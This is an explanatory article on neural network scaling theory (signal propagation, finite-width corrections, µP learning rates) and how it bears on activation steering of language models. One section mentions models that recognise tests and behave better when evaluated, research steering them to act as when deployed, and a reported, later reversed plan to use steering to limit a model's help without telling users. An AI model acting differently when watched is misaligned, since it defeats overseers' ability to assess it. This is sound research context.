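# Neural network scaling theory and the effects of activation steering

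## Width, depth, parameterisation and steering vectors

A neural network passes lists of numbers, called vectors, through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a large table of adjustable numbers called weights. Neural network scaling theory describes how the numbers inside a network change as engineers make it wider or deeper, and how they must adjust the starting weights and the pace of training in response. It is distinct from scaling laws, which are empirical curves relating a model's error to its size, data and computing budget. Activation steering changes a trained language model's output by adding a chosen vector to the numbers flowing through the model while it runs, without changing its weights.

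Scaling theory and activation steering both deal with how a small change to a network's activations at one point affects later layers. In scaling theory the change usually comes from a training step or random noise, while in steering a person chooses it. This similarity raises the question of how much of the theory applies to steering. Stating that question precisely requires a few definitions and one calculation.

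### Layers and the residual stream

The simplest kind of layer takes a vector h, an ordered list of n numbers, and turns it into another one:

h′ = φ(Wh)

Here W is an n-by-n matrix of weights and φ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. The vector that a layer passes on for a given input is its *activation*. The *width*, n, is the number of entries in that vector, and the *depth*, L, is the number of layers. Each entry of Wh is a sum of n products of a weight and an entry of h, and much of scaling theory is about how large that sum gets.

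Most language models are transformers, and these have an extra feature that matters here. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector. From then on no block of the network replaces the vector. Each block computes something from it and adds the result:

h′ = h + F(h)

The added part, F(h), is the output of the *residual branch*. It comes from an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network of ordinary layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the *residual stream* and describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. Because the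 stream is a sum, anything added to it, including a steering vector, stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### Gradients and Jacobians

Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network's output is. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, and each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way downhill:

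ΔW = −η × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The factor η is the *learning rate*. If it is too small, the network barely learns, and if it is too large, the weights overshoot and training can fail.

The *Jacobian* applies the same idea to activations. Suppose that somebody nudges the activation at one layer by a small vector δ. The activation at some later layer then changes by approximately

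Jδ

where J is a matrix, and the entry in its row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the later activation moves when entry j of the earlier one does. For one transformer block, J is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the residual branch: the nudge itself passes through untouched, and the block adds its own reaction on top.

A matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Its *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. This gives an upper bound on the length of the resulting vector, but Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) point out in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that the bound can be very loose, because a vector may lie mostly along directions that the matrix shrinks. Two nudges, or *perturbations*, of the same length can therefore have very different effects. A perturbation's *alignment* is how far it points along the directions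 that later weights respond to, and is unrelated to aligning AI with human aims. The *gain* at a given layer is the change in an output per unit of perturbation at that layer.

### Sums that grow like √n and sums that grow like n

Results in scaling theory are mostly about rates of growth, written in Θ notation. Yang and colleagues define f(n) = Θ(g(n)) to mean that there are two positive constants c and C such that f(n) lies between c·g(n) and C·g(n) for all sufficiently large n. For example, if n is the width, 3√n + 10 is Θ(√n), and quadrupling the width roughly doubles it once n is large. A quantity that is Θ(1) neither blows up nor vanishes as the network widens. Because the notation drops constants, it can describe how a quantity should change between two widths, but not its value at either.

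The sum of n numbers, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, is zero on average but rarely exactly zero. Squaring the sum and averaging over many sets of tosses cancels the cross terms and leaves n terms equal to 1, so the sum's typical distance from zero is √n. If all the numbers have the same sign, the distance is n. For n = 4,096, the width of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the two distances are 64 and 4,096.

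Cases in between behave more like the second than one might expect. Suppose the coin is slightly unfair, so that 52.5% of the signs are positive. With 256 terms, the bias contributes about 13 to the total and the random scatter is about 16, so the bias is hard to see. With 4,096 terms, the bias contributes about 205 and the scatter is 64. A weak correlation can therefore dominate the total in a wide network even if it is hard to detect in a narrow one.

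Both kinds of sum occur in every network. Engineers draw the starting weights at random, so at the outset the products in Wh have unrelated signs and add up at the √n rate. Changes that come from training are different. For a single training example, the update to W has the form

ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before φ acts on it, and hᵀ is the incoming activation written as a row. Feed the same h through the updated layer and the new contribution contains hᵀh, which is h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ². Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a long paper on how to choose training settings for large networks, makes the general version of this point: random starting weights follow the central limit theorem and give √n, while trained-in changes meet activations that are correlated with them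 and follow the law of large numbers, which gives n.

The same sum appears in activation steering. Leaving aside a normalisation step, a transformer's score for a candidate next token is the dot product of a weight vector w with the final residual stream, w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ. Adding a vector v to that stream shifts the score by w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. If all the entries have size 1 and v is unrelated to w, the shift is around 64 at width 4,096. If v has the same length but points exactly along w, the shift is 4,096.

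### Length, entry size and relative size

The "size" of a vector h with n entries can mean either its length or the typical size of its entries. The length, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Tensor Programs V* defines the typical entry size through ‖h‖²/n, the average squared entry. A vector of 4,096 entries, each of size 1, has length √4,096 = 64 but a typical entry size of 1. When theorists ask for activations of stable size, they generally mean that the entries should stay stable as n grows, which requires the length to grow as √n.

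If activation entries have size 1, the activation has length 32 at width 1,024 and length 64 at width 4,096. A perturbation of length 8 is therefore a quarter as long as the activation at the first width and an eighth as long at the second. This ratio is the perturbation's *relative size*. Because it has no units, it is the obvious quantity to hold fixed when comparing networks. However, it doesn't measure alignment, so two perturbations with the same relative size can differ in effect by the factor of 64 above, or by more in a wider model.

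### What a parameterisation is

*Hyperparameters* are numbers that are chosen before training and that training does not adjust. They include the spread of the random starting weights, the learning rate, and sometimes fixed multipliers inside the network. A *parameterisation* is a set of rules for changing hyperparameters as the network changes shape. *Tensor Programs V* uses the term for rules that fix how a hyperparameter scales, but not necessarily its exact value. For example, a parameterisation may require the variance of the starting weights to halve when the network's width n doubles. The variance is then c/n, and the constant c still has to be found by trial.

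The paper motivates the idea with a toy problem that doesn't involve a network. The problem is to add n random numbers with mean zero and variance one, multiply the total by c, and find the c that minimises the average of some function of the result. Since the total has typical size √n, the best c shrinks as n grows. If the best c is 0.5 for n = 256, using 0.5 for n = 4,096 would make the result four times too large. But if c is written as a/√n, the best a is 8 for the small problem and still about 8 for the large one, where it gives c = 0.125. Tuning a instead of c therefore makes it possible to reuse the small problem's best value on the large one.

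In a network, some sums grow like √n and others like n, and a correct set of rules has to handle both at once. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is one such set for width. For depth, a common approach is to shrink what each block adds to the residual stream by a factor such as 1/√L, called a branch multiplier.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector v is a fixed vector with as many entries as the residual stream. To steer, one picks a layer and replaces the activation there:

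h → h + αv

The number α is the *steering strength*, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the intended behaviour does not appear if the strength is too low, and that the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too high.

Where does v come from? In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built it from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. One pair is a noisy basis, since the two words differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice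 question with two different answer letters attached, one letter matching the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. They take the activation at the answer letter in both versions and average the differences:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation over the prompts that show the behaviour and μ₋ the mean over those that do not. The coin-toss sum explains why averaging helps. Whatever is peculiar to individual pairs has unrelated signs, so over N independent pairs it adds up like √N and, after division by N, shrinks like 1/√N. What the pairs have in common survives at full size. Four hundred pairs cut the noise by a factor of about 20. Averaging does nothing about a confound that all the pairs share.

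According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), this difference-of-means recipe is the most widely used. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also uses it, but lists two alternatives. One trains simple classifiers on individual attention heads and shifts only the most informative heads. The other takes the main axis of variation among the difference vectors. Papers also differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, whereas *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the model.

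Researchers have no standard unit for α. *Steering Awareness* does not normalise its vectors, so α = 2 means twice an arbitrary norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that such raw units are the convention, although the norm of the residual stream grows with model size. Several recent papers instead measure steering strength relative to the size of the activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides the norm of the change by the norm of the original activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides by the typical norm of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the change as a fraction of each activation's norm, because the same raw α could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

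### Four senses of "predictable"

Whether theory can predict the effect of a steering vector depends on which effect is meant. The term covers at least four things, and one can easily occur without the others. For example, a random vector might shift later activations by a very predictable distance without producing any recognisable behaviour.

The most modest question is how far a given v, α and layer will move later activations or the final scores. Safety researchers need to know this to interpret a failure. If they steer a model toward deception and its behaviour doesn't change, either the model has no deceptive tendency that the vector can reach, or the effect faded before it reached the output. Developers who use steering in products would also want a bound on how much it disturbs ordinary requests that it catches by mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos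 5*, describes one plan for such use. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, named steering vectors among the methods the company would use to limit the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours.

For small α, the Jacobian gives an output change of about αJv, so doubling the strength doubles the effect and flipping the sign reverses it. Where this proportionality holds, a test at low strength can be used to predict the effect of stronger steering, without having to steer a model with dangerous capabilities strongly to find out. It cannot hold for every α, because φ and other steps in the network are non-linear. It also depends on what is measured. If the gap between the scores of two answers rises in proportion to α, from 0 to 2 to 4, the probability of the favoured answer rises unevenly, from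 50% to 88% to 98%.

Most people who steer models care about the resulting behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues chose behaviours relevant to safety, among them sycophancy, refusal, survival instinct and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). Steering may also help evaluators, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, propose steering such a model so that it acts during the test as it would in use. As Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against this kind of awareness before its release, partly with vectors built from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. A wrong prediction about behaviour would be a serious problem here, because if the vector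 also made the model more compliant or more careless, the evaluator would mistake those side effects for the model's own character.

Finally, a small model's response to steering might predict a large one's. *Tensor Programs V* describes a similar approach for training, in which hyperparameters are tuned on a small network and copied to a large one. A safety team would like to do the same for steering, because experiments on the largest models are expensive and because it would help to know whether a control method will still work on a model that nobody has trained yet. The vector itself cannot be copied, since a list of 1,024 numbers does not fit a stream of 4,096, but the same prompts, relative depth and relative size could be used to make a new one. Scaling theory gives some reason to hope that matching relative size makes the perturbations comparable, but much less reason to think that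 the larger model's later layers will respond to the new vector in the same way.

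## How a small change travels through a deep random network

The oldest case in this literature is simpler than a transformer. The network has no residual stream, so a perturbation reaches the output only if every layer passes it on. It is fully connected, meaning that every entry of one layer feeds every entry of the next, and nobody has trained it yet, so its weights are still random. Each layer computes

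z′ = Wφ(z) + b

where z is the vector of *pre-activations*, the sums before φ acts on them, and b is a vector of added constants called biases. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and the biases have variance σ_b². Dividing by n offsets the √n growth of random sums, so the typical entry size does not depend on the width. What remains to choose is σ_w², σ_b² and the function φ.

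### The growth factor for one layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived the factor by which such a layer stretches a small perturbation. Suppose that somebody adds a small vector δ to z. Then φ(z_j) changes by about φ′(z_j)δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ, and entry i of the next layer changes by

δ′_i = Σ_j W_ij φ′(z_j) δ_j

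This is a sum of n terms with unrelated signs. Squaring it and averaging over the random weights cancels the cross terms, just as with the coin tosses, and leaves (σ_w²/n) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² δ_j². The next layer has n entries like this one, so the squared length of the whole change is on average

σ_w² Σ_j φ′(z_j)² δ_j²

One more assumption finishes the job. If δ is a random perturbation, its large entries have no tendency to fall where φ is steep or where it is flat. The slopes can then come out of the sum as an average:

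‖δ′‖² ≈ χ‖δ‖², with χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

Here E[…] is the average over the entries of z. In a wide network those entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, because each is a sum of many independent terms. Its width stops changing after a few layers. Poole and colleagues found that four layers were often enough with φ = tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. From then on χ is the same at every layer. It depends on σ_w², σ_b² and φ, but not on the particular weights, the input or the direction of δ.

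In the formula, larger weights amplify the perturbation but also push more entries into the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero and the perturbation nearly vanishes.

### Order, chaos and the boundary

Since χ multiplies the squared length, the length grows by a factor of √χ per layer and χ^(L/2) over L layers. With χ = 1.05, a perturbation is about 11.5 times as long after 100 layers. With χ = 0.95, it shrinks to about 8% of its original length. A difference of 0.1 in χ therefore changes the final length by a factor of about 150. Physicists often use the logarithm instead. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ = ½ ln χ, for which the length grows like e^(λL). The exponent is positive when χ > 1 and negative when χ < 1.

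When χ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*. The difference between any two inputs is also a perturbation, so it shrinks with depth, and different inputs end up with nearly the same activations. When χ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, and inputs that start close together drift apart. They eventually stop separating because tanh has a limited range. Poole and colleagues found that the correlation between two inputs settles at some value below 1, typically after about 20 layers. The 11.5-fold growth therefore holds only for a perturbation that is still small after growing that much.

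Poole and colleagues showed that, in the chaotic phase, a smooth curve of inputs becomes exponentially more bent as it passes through the layers, and argued that this is one source of the power of deep networks. But a network that can represent very complicated functions may still be impossible to train.

The boundary is χ = 1, which researchers call the *edge of chaos*. For tanh it is a line of settings that starts at σ_w² = 1 with no biases and runs through, for example, σ_w² = 1.95 with σ_b² = 0.09. For ReLU one can find it without any calculus. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, and without biases each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average squared slope is therefore ½, which gives

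χ = σ_w²/2

This equals 1 when σ_w² = 2, which means the weights have variance 2/n. Engineers widely use this setting, called He initialisation.

With ReLU and variance 1/n instead, χ would be ½, and a perturbation would shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 100 layers. But ReLU without biases passes on any rescaling of its input, so the activation would shrink by the same factor and the perturbation's relative size would stay the same. This matters for any comparison with steering because χ tracks the perturbation's absolute length, which changes at the same rate as its relative size only where the activation's length is steady.

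There is also a catch on the boundary itself. It preserves small differences but not large ones. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes ε for one minus the correlation between two inputs, and for smooth functions such as tanh gives its value after ℓ layers as

ε_ℓ = ε₀ / (1 + κε₀ℓ)

where κ grows with the size of the pre-activations. Take κ = 0.02 and 100 layers. A pair of inputs with ε₀ = 0.01 ends at 0.0098, almost unchanged, while an uncorrelated pair with ε₀ = 1 ends at 0.33. The growth factor comes from a linear approximation, and the curvature of φ spoils it once the difference is big enough.

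### A test of which depths could be trained

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the growth factor into a prediction about training. In the ordered phase they defined a depth scale

ξ = −1 / ln χ

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the squared difference between two inputs falls by a factor of e. For χ = 0.95 it is 19.5 layers, and at the boundary it is infinite. A related formula covers the chaotic phase, where ξ measures how fast the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value. The hypothesis was that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output, so the trainable depth should be a modest multiple of ξ.

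Gradients follow nearly the same rule. They travel backwards through the same weights and slopes, so their squared length also changes by a factor of χ per layer. Schoenholz and colleagues checked this in random networks with 240 layers of width 300. The gradients shrank exponentially in the ordered phase and grew exponentially in the chaotic phase, over many orders of magnitude. The measured rates matched the theory well except close to the boundary between the phases, where the researchers attribute the deviations mainly to the networks' finite size.

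For the training test they built networks between 10 and 300 layers deep, set σ_b² to 0.05 and varied σ_w² from 1 to 4. They trained them on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects), using two training algorithms and between 200 and 14,000 training steps. Networks seemed to be trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ, and this limit did not visibly depend on the data, the algorithm or the training time. The limit would be about 117 layers for χ = 0.95 and 57 for χ = 0.9.

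The shape of the trainable region is good evidence for the theory, because the theory uses no information about the images. Schoenholz and colleagues read the number six off their plots rather than deriving it from the theory, and wrote that it would be interesting to know why it takes that value. A value of six means that training still worked after the signal had faded by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

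Deep networks might fail to train because their gradients become too small or too large, or because different inputs become indistinguishable. The two normally occur together, since χ controls both, but a follow-up experiment helped to separate them using *dropout*, which randomly silences some entries of each layer during training. Near the boundary, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable but makes even two copies of the same input drift apart, because different entries are silenced in each copy. The boundary disappears and ξ becomes finite everywhere. With only 1% of the entries silenced, the greatest trainable depth fell to about 100 layers, which showed that stable gradients were not enough to make deeper networks trainable. Again, ξ predicted the trainable region.

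### What changes when the width is finite

The analysis so far treats an average over n entries as exact. In a real layer, the average is slightly off, and the error varies between layers and between networks. A deep network multiplies many of these slightly inexact factors together, so their combined error can be large.

For ReLU with weight variance 2/n, the size of the error in one layer takes only a few lines. The layer multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by

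(1/n) Σ_i 2s_i g_i²

where g_i is a standard Gaussian number and s_i is 1 if entry i is switched on and 0 if ReLU has switched it off, with equal chances. Each term has mean 2 × ½ × 1 = 1, as it should on the boundary. The average of its square is 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3. Its variance is therefore 6 − 1 = 5, and the average of n such terms has variance 5/n.

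The logarithm of the final squared length is the sum of the logarithms of L such factors, so it behaves like a random walk with L steps. Its variance should be about 5L/n. The walk also drifts downwards. Caesar illustrates why with a simpler example in which each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One step up and one step down give 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the quantity shrinks in most networks. The average over many networks stays at 1 because the quantity grows large in a few of them.

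Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the precise version. The hard part was showing that the on-off pattern of a ReLU network, which depends on all the earlier weights, can stand in for independent coin tosses. For a perturbation of length 1 entering a network of constant width with Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the squared length at the output is close to a Gaussian with

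mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/n

The approximation improves as the network's width and depth grow at a fixed ratio. The logarithm of the length is half the logarithm of the squared length, so it has mean −β/4 and variance β/4, or 5L/(4n). A quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian has a *log-normal* distribution, which has a long tail of large values.

For a network with 100 layers of width 1,000, β is 0.5 and the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 0.35. For 100 layers of width 100, β is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The table gives the corresponding lengths and adds a third network with the same width as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. All three have χ = 1 exactly, so the infinite-width theory predicts a final length of 1 for each.

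| Width (100 layers) | L/n | Median final length | Range containing 95% of networks | Networks with a final length above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.37 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.44 to 1.76 | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 2.6 | 13% |

At width 1,000, the theory is fairly accurate for a single network, to within a factor of about two. At width 100, it no longer describes a single network well. The perturbation's squared length, averaged over many networks, is still exactly 1, but seven in eight networks fall below that average, and the typical network shrinks the perturbation as though χ were about 0.975.

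### Why the ratio L/n matters

Each layer contributes a variance proportional to 1/n and there are L layers, so the total depends on L/n. Widening a network therefore does not make its behaviour more predictable if its depth grows in proportion. For example, a network with 1,000 layers of width 1,000 has the same spread as one with 100 layers of width 100. If the layers have different widths, β becomes 5(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L), and narrower layers add more variance. One layer of width 10 adds as much as 100 layers of width 1,000.

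This also explains why "the limit of a large network" is ambiguous. If the width goes to infinity first, the randomness disappears and χ describes every network exactly, however many layers are then added. If the width stays fixed while the depth goes to infinity, the logarithm of the length diverges. Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, sorts the literature by these two orders and a third option, in which width and depth grow together at a fixed ratio, giving the log-normal result.

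Roberts and Yaida (2021) organise *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Hanin, around this ratio. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width theory describes the network fairly well. When it is small but not negligible, a correction of order 1/n is enough. When it is much larger than 1, networks vary so much from one random draw to the next that no simple description works, and Roberts and Yaida call them "overly deep". They say that most networks in practical use have fairly small ratios.

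Hanin and Nica's proof relies on special properties of ReLU, but *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023) showed that the fluctuations of the gradients also grow in proportion to L/n for a class of activation functions that includes tanh, at least to leading order in 1/n. Hanin calls L/n the "effective network depth". *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the joint limit of large width and large depth as largely open.

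### Moving the boundary for a real network

If a typical network shrinks perturbations on the infinite-width boundary, its own boundary must be elsewhere. Calculations that averaged over many networks showed no shift of order 1/n, but simulations showed the transition at larger weights. Caesar calculated the drift of the random walk for tanh and found that both results could be right. In a typical network, which is what anyone training a single network will probably get, a perturbation keeps its length at a larger σ_w² than the infinite-width theory gives, by about 8/n when σ_b² is 0.05. The average length over networks stays constant at a slightly smaller σ_w², because rare networks with large growth dominate the average.

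The shift is small, but its effect accumulates over many layers. At width 64, the formula gives an increase in σ_w² of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Without the correction, the typical squared distance between two nearby inputs shrinks 14-fold over 100 layers. On the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output, compared with 83% on the corrected boundary.

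Caesar also tested the mechanism by replacing the Gaussian weights with random rotations, which preserve the length of every vector and so remove most of the noise. The shift fell to about a quarter of its size, roughly as the theory predicts. The measured value was still 13 to 18% below the calculated one, and Caesar did not find out why.

To test whether the finite-width correction helps training, Caesar trained 100 tanh networks per setting on MNIST, each with 96 layers of width 64. Networks with the common choice of σ_w² = 1 and no biases, the starting point of the infinite-width boundary, reached an average accuracy of 71%. Networks further along the same boundary, with a suitably adjusted first layer, reached 89.3%. Those on the corrected boundary reached 90.3%, a difference within statistical error. Caesar attributes most of the gain over the common choice to the position along the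 boundary and the adjusted first layer. The finite-width correction had no detectable effect on final accuracy, even though such a correction can change the gradients greatly.

### What the random network leaves out

Four features separate this case from a language model.

*Residual connections* change a perturbation's growth most directly. Each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the growth depends on how strongly each block contributes and need not be exponential in the same way. Roberts and Yaida also find that their description holds up to a larger ratio L/n when a network has residual connections.

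*Normalisation* steps rescale the activation and can shrink or enlarge a perturbation along with it. This makes the perturbation's size relative to the activation more informative than its absolute length. Measurements are needed to determine how fast perturbations grow in actual transformers.

*Attention* lets a perturbation at one token spread to others, and the perturbation can also change how much each token attends to the others. The calculation above includes neither effect because it follows a single vector through one chain of layers.

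Training undermines the derivation, because the cross terms cancelled on the assumption that the weights were unrelated to the perturbation. Even in an untrained network, a perturbation chosen by looking at the weights can grow more than a random one. A large square Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/n leaves the length of a random vector about the same, but roughly doubles the length of a vector in its most sensitive direction. After training, the weights are correlated with the activations the network has seen. A steering vector is a difference between such activations, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like a random δ.

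## How activations, gradients and updates scale with width

Each training update adds a term to the weights that depends on the current activations, so from the first step the weights are related to the activations. Working through one step shows how large the resulting sums are and why the learning rate must change as the network gets wider. The same arithmetic gives the effect of adding a perturbation to the activations by hand.

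### One network and one training step

The smallest network with every kind of weight has three layers:

h = Ux

z = Wh

f = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

The input x has the same number of entries at any width. The input weights U turn it into n activations, the hidden weights W mix those into n new ones, and the output weights v combine them into a single number f. This network omits the function φ, which would change the constants but not the powers of n.

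At the start of training, the entries of U have size 1 and those of W have size 1/√n. Each entry of z is then a sum of n terms of size 1/√n with unrelated signs, so it has size √n × 1/√n = 1. In the standard parameterisation the entries of v also have size 1/√n, and f has size 1 for the same reason.

Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to f, and suppose that it has size 1. The chain rule gives the gradients:

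- for the output weight v_i, g z_i
- for the hidden weight W_ij, g v_i h_j
- for the input weight U_ik, g (Wᵀv)_i x_k

Multiplying v by a random matrix leaves the size of its entries alone, so these gradients have sizes 1, 1/√n and 1/√n. Training subtracts η times each gradient. If the same x then passes through the network again, each layer's own update changes that layer's result by

- output: −ηg (z₁² + … + zₙ²), which has size ηn
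- hidden: −ηg v_i (h₁² + … + hₙ²), which has size η√n
- input: −ηg (Wᵀv)_i (x₁² + x₂² + …), which has size η/√n

The first two contain a sum of n squares, which grows like n. In the third, the number of squares does not depend on the width.

Widening the network from 256 to 4,096 with the same η makes the change in the output 16 times larger, the change in the hidden layer 4 times larger, and the change in the input layer 4 times smaller. No single learning rate can return all three to their original size. Dividing η by 16, for example, restores the change in the output but leaves the change in the hidden layer at a quarter of its original size and the change in the input layer at 1/64.

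### Three sets of rules

The *neural tangent parameterisation* starts every weight at size 1, divides each layer's result by the square root of its number of inputs, and uses one learning rate for all layers. Yang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to keeping the standard initial weights and dividing each layer's learning rate by its number of inputs. As the network widens, training still changes the output by a stable amount, but it changes the activations inside the network less and less.

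µP instead requires every layer to change by an amount that neither grows nor vanishes. It starts the output weights at size 1/n, which shrinks the gradients of the other two layers to size 1/n as well, and then gives each layer its own learning rate. The table applies the formulas above to plain gradient descent. The last column counts only the effect of each layer's own update.

| Parameterisation | Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate | Change after one step |
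|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Input | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(1/√n) |
| Standard | Hidden | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) | Θ(√n) |
| Standard | Output | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) | Θ(n) |
| Neural tangent | Input | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(1/√n) |
| Neural tangent | Hidden | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1/√n) |
| Neural tangent | Output | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) |
| µP | Input | Θ(1) | Θ(n) | Θ(1) |
| µP | Hidden | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) |
| µP | Output | Θ(1/n²) | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) |

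Why not keep the standard output weights and adjust only the learning rates? The answer lies in how changes in one layer reach the next. After a step, the hidden layer's total change is

Δz = ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, group the terms that contain ΔW as the layer's *effective* update and call W Δh the *propagating* update, since it passes on a change from earlier layers. Multiplying Δh by a random W leaves its entries about the same size, even when Δh depends on W. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with the vector Wᵀ1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Wᵀ1 is strongly correlated with W, yet each entry of WWᵀ1 is only about 1 plus a standard Gaussian variable.

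The output layer has no such protection. The update made Δz proportional to v, so each term in the sum v₁Δz₁ + … + vₙΔzₙ is proportional to a square, and the sum grows like n. If the output weights have size 1/√n and the hidden activations change by the desired amount, which is of size 1, the output changes by n × 1/√n = √n. Output weights of size 1/n reduce this change to size 1. They also shrink the initial output as 1/√n, but this is harmless because one training step brings the output back to size 1.

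Engineers have trained many successful models with the standard parameterisation, even though this arithmetic seems to rule it out. Haas and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, g is the gap between the output and its target, so an output of size n makes the next gradient n times larger and training diverges. Language models use cross-entropy, which depends on the output scores only through the probabilities computed from them. Its derivative with respect to each score is a probability minus 0 or 1, so its size never exceeds 1.

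For gradient descent with a learning rate of n^(−α), Haas and colleagues prove that training with cross-entropy is stable for any α of at least ½. For α between ½ and 1, the output scores grow with width, while the loss and the hidden activations stay bounded. At α = ½, the hidden layers of a standard network change by Θ(1), as they do under µP, so the network can learn features at large width, but its output scores grow like √n. With squared error, there is no range of α in which the scores grow with width and training stays stable.

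### Why Adam's hidden learning rate falls as 1/n

Under plain gradient descent, µP keeps the hidden learning rate constant as width grows. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

Consider the simplest version, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The gradient of W_ij is g v_i h_j, so its sign is the sign of g v_i times the sign of h_j. When h passes through the updated layer, entry i of z changes by

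−η × sign(g v_i) × (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₙ|)

Absolute values cannot cancel, so the change is proportional to ηn. If the entries of h are standard Gaussian numbers, their average absolute value is about 0.8. Entries of z have a typical size of 1 before the step. With η = 0.001, one step would move an entry by about 0.2 at width 256 and by about 3.3 at width 4,096. The learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep the change from growing with width.

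| Weights | Change with a fixed Adam rate | µP rate for Adam | Change with the µP rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Θ(1) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) |
| Hidden | Θ(n) | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) |
| Output | Θ(n) | Θ(1/n) | Θ(1) |

The input weights of a language model are its embeddings, one vector per token. The model looks up a token's vector instead of summing over the width, so the embedding learning rate doesn't need to shrink as the width n grows. Scaling a single global learning rate by 1/n to keep the hidden layers stable would nearly freeze the embeddings of a wide model. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) single out this mismatch as the most important difference between µP and standard practice.

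Attention layers need a correction for the same reason. They take the dot product of a query and a key, each a vector with d entries, and usually divide it by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. But the model computes queries and keys from overlapping information, so training correlates them and their dot product grows like d. µP therefore divides by d instead.

Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. Under µP the hidden gradients shrink as 1/n, so in a wide enough network ε is much larger than the gradients and the updates shrink toward zero. *GQA-μP* (2026) concludes that ε must also shrink as 1/n.

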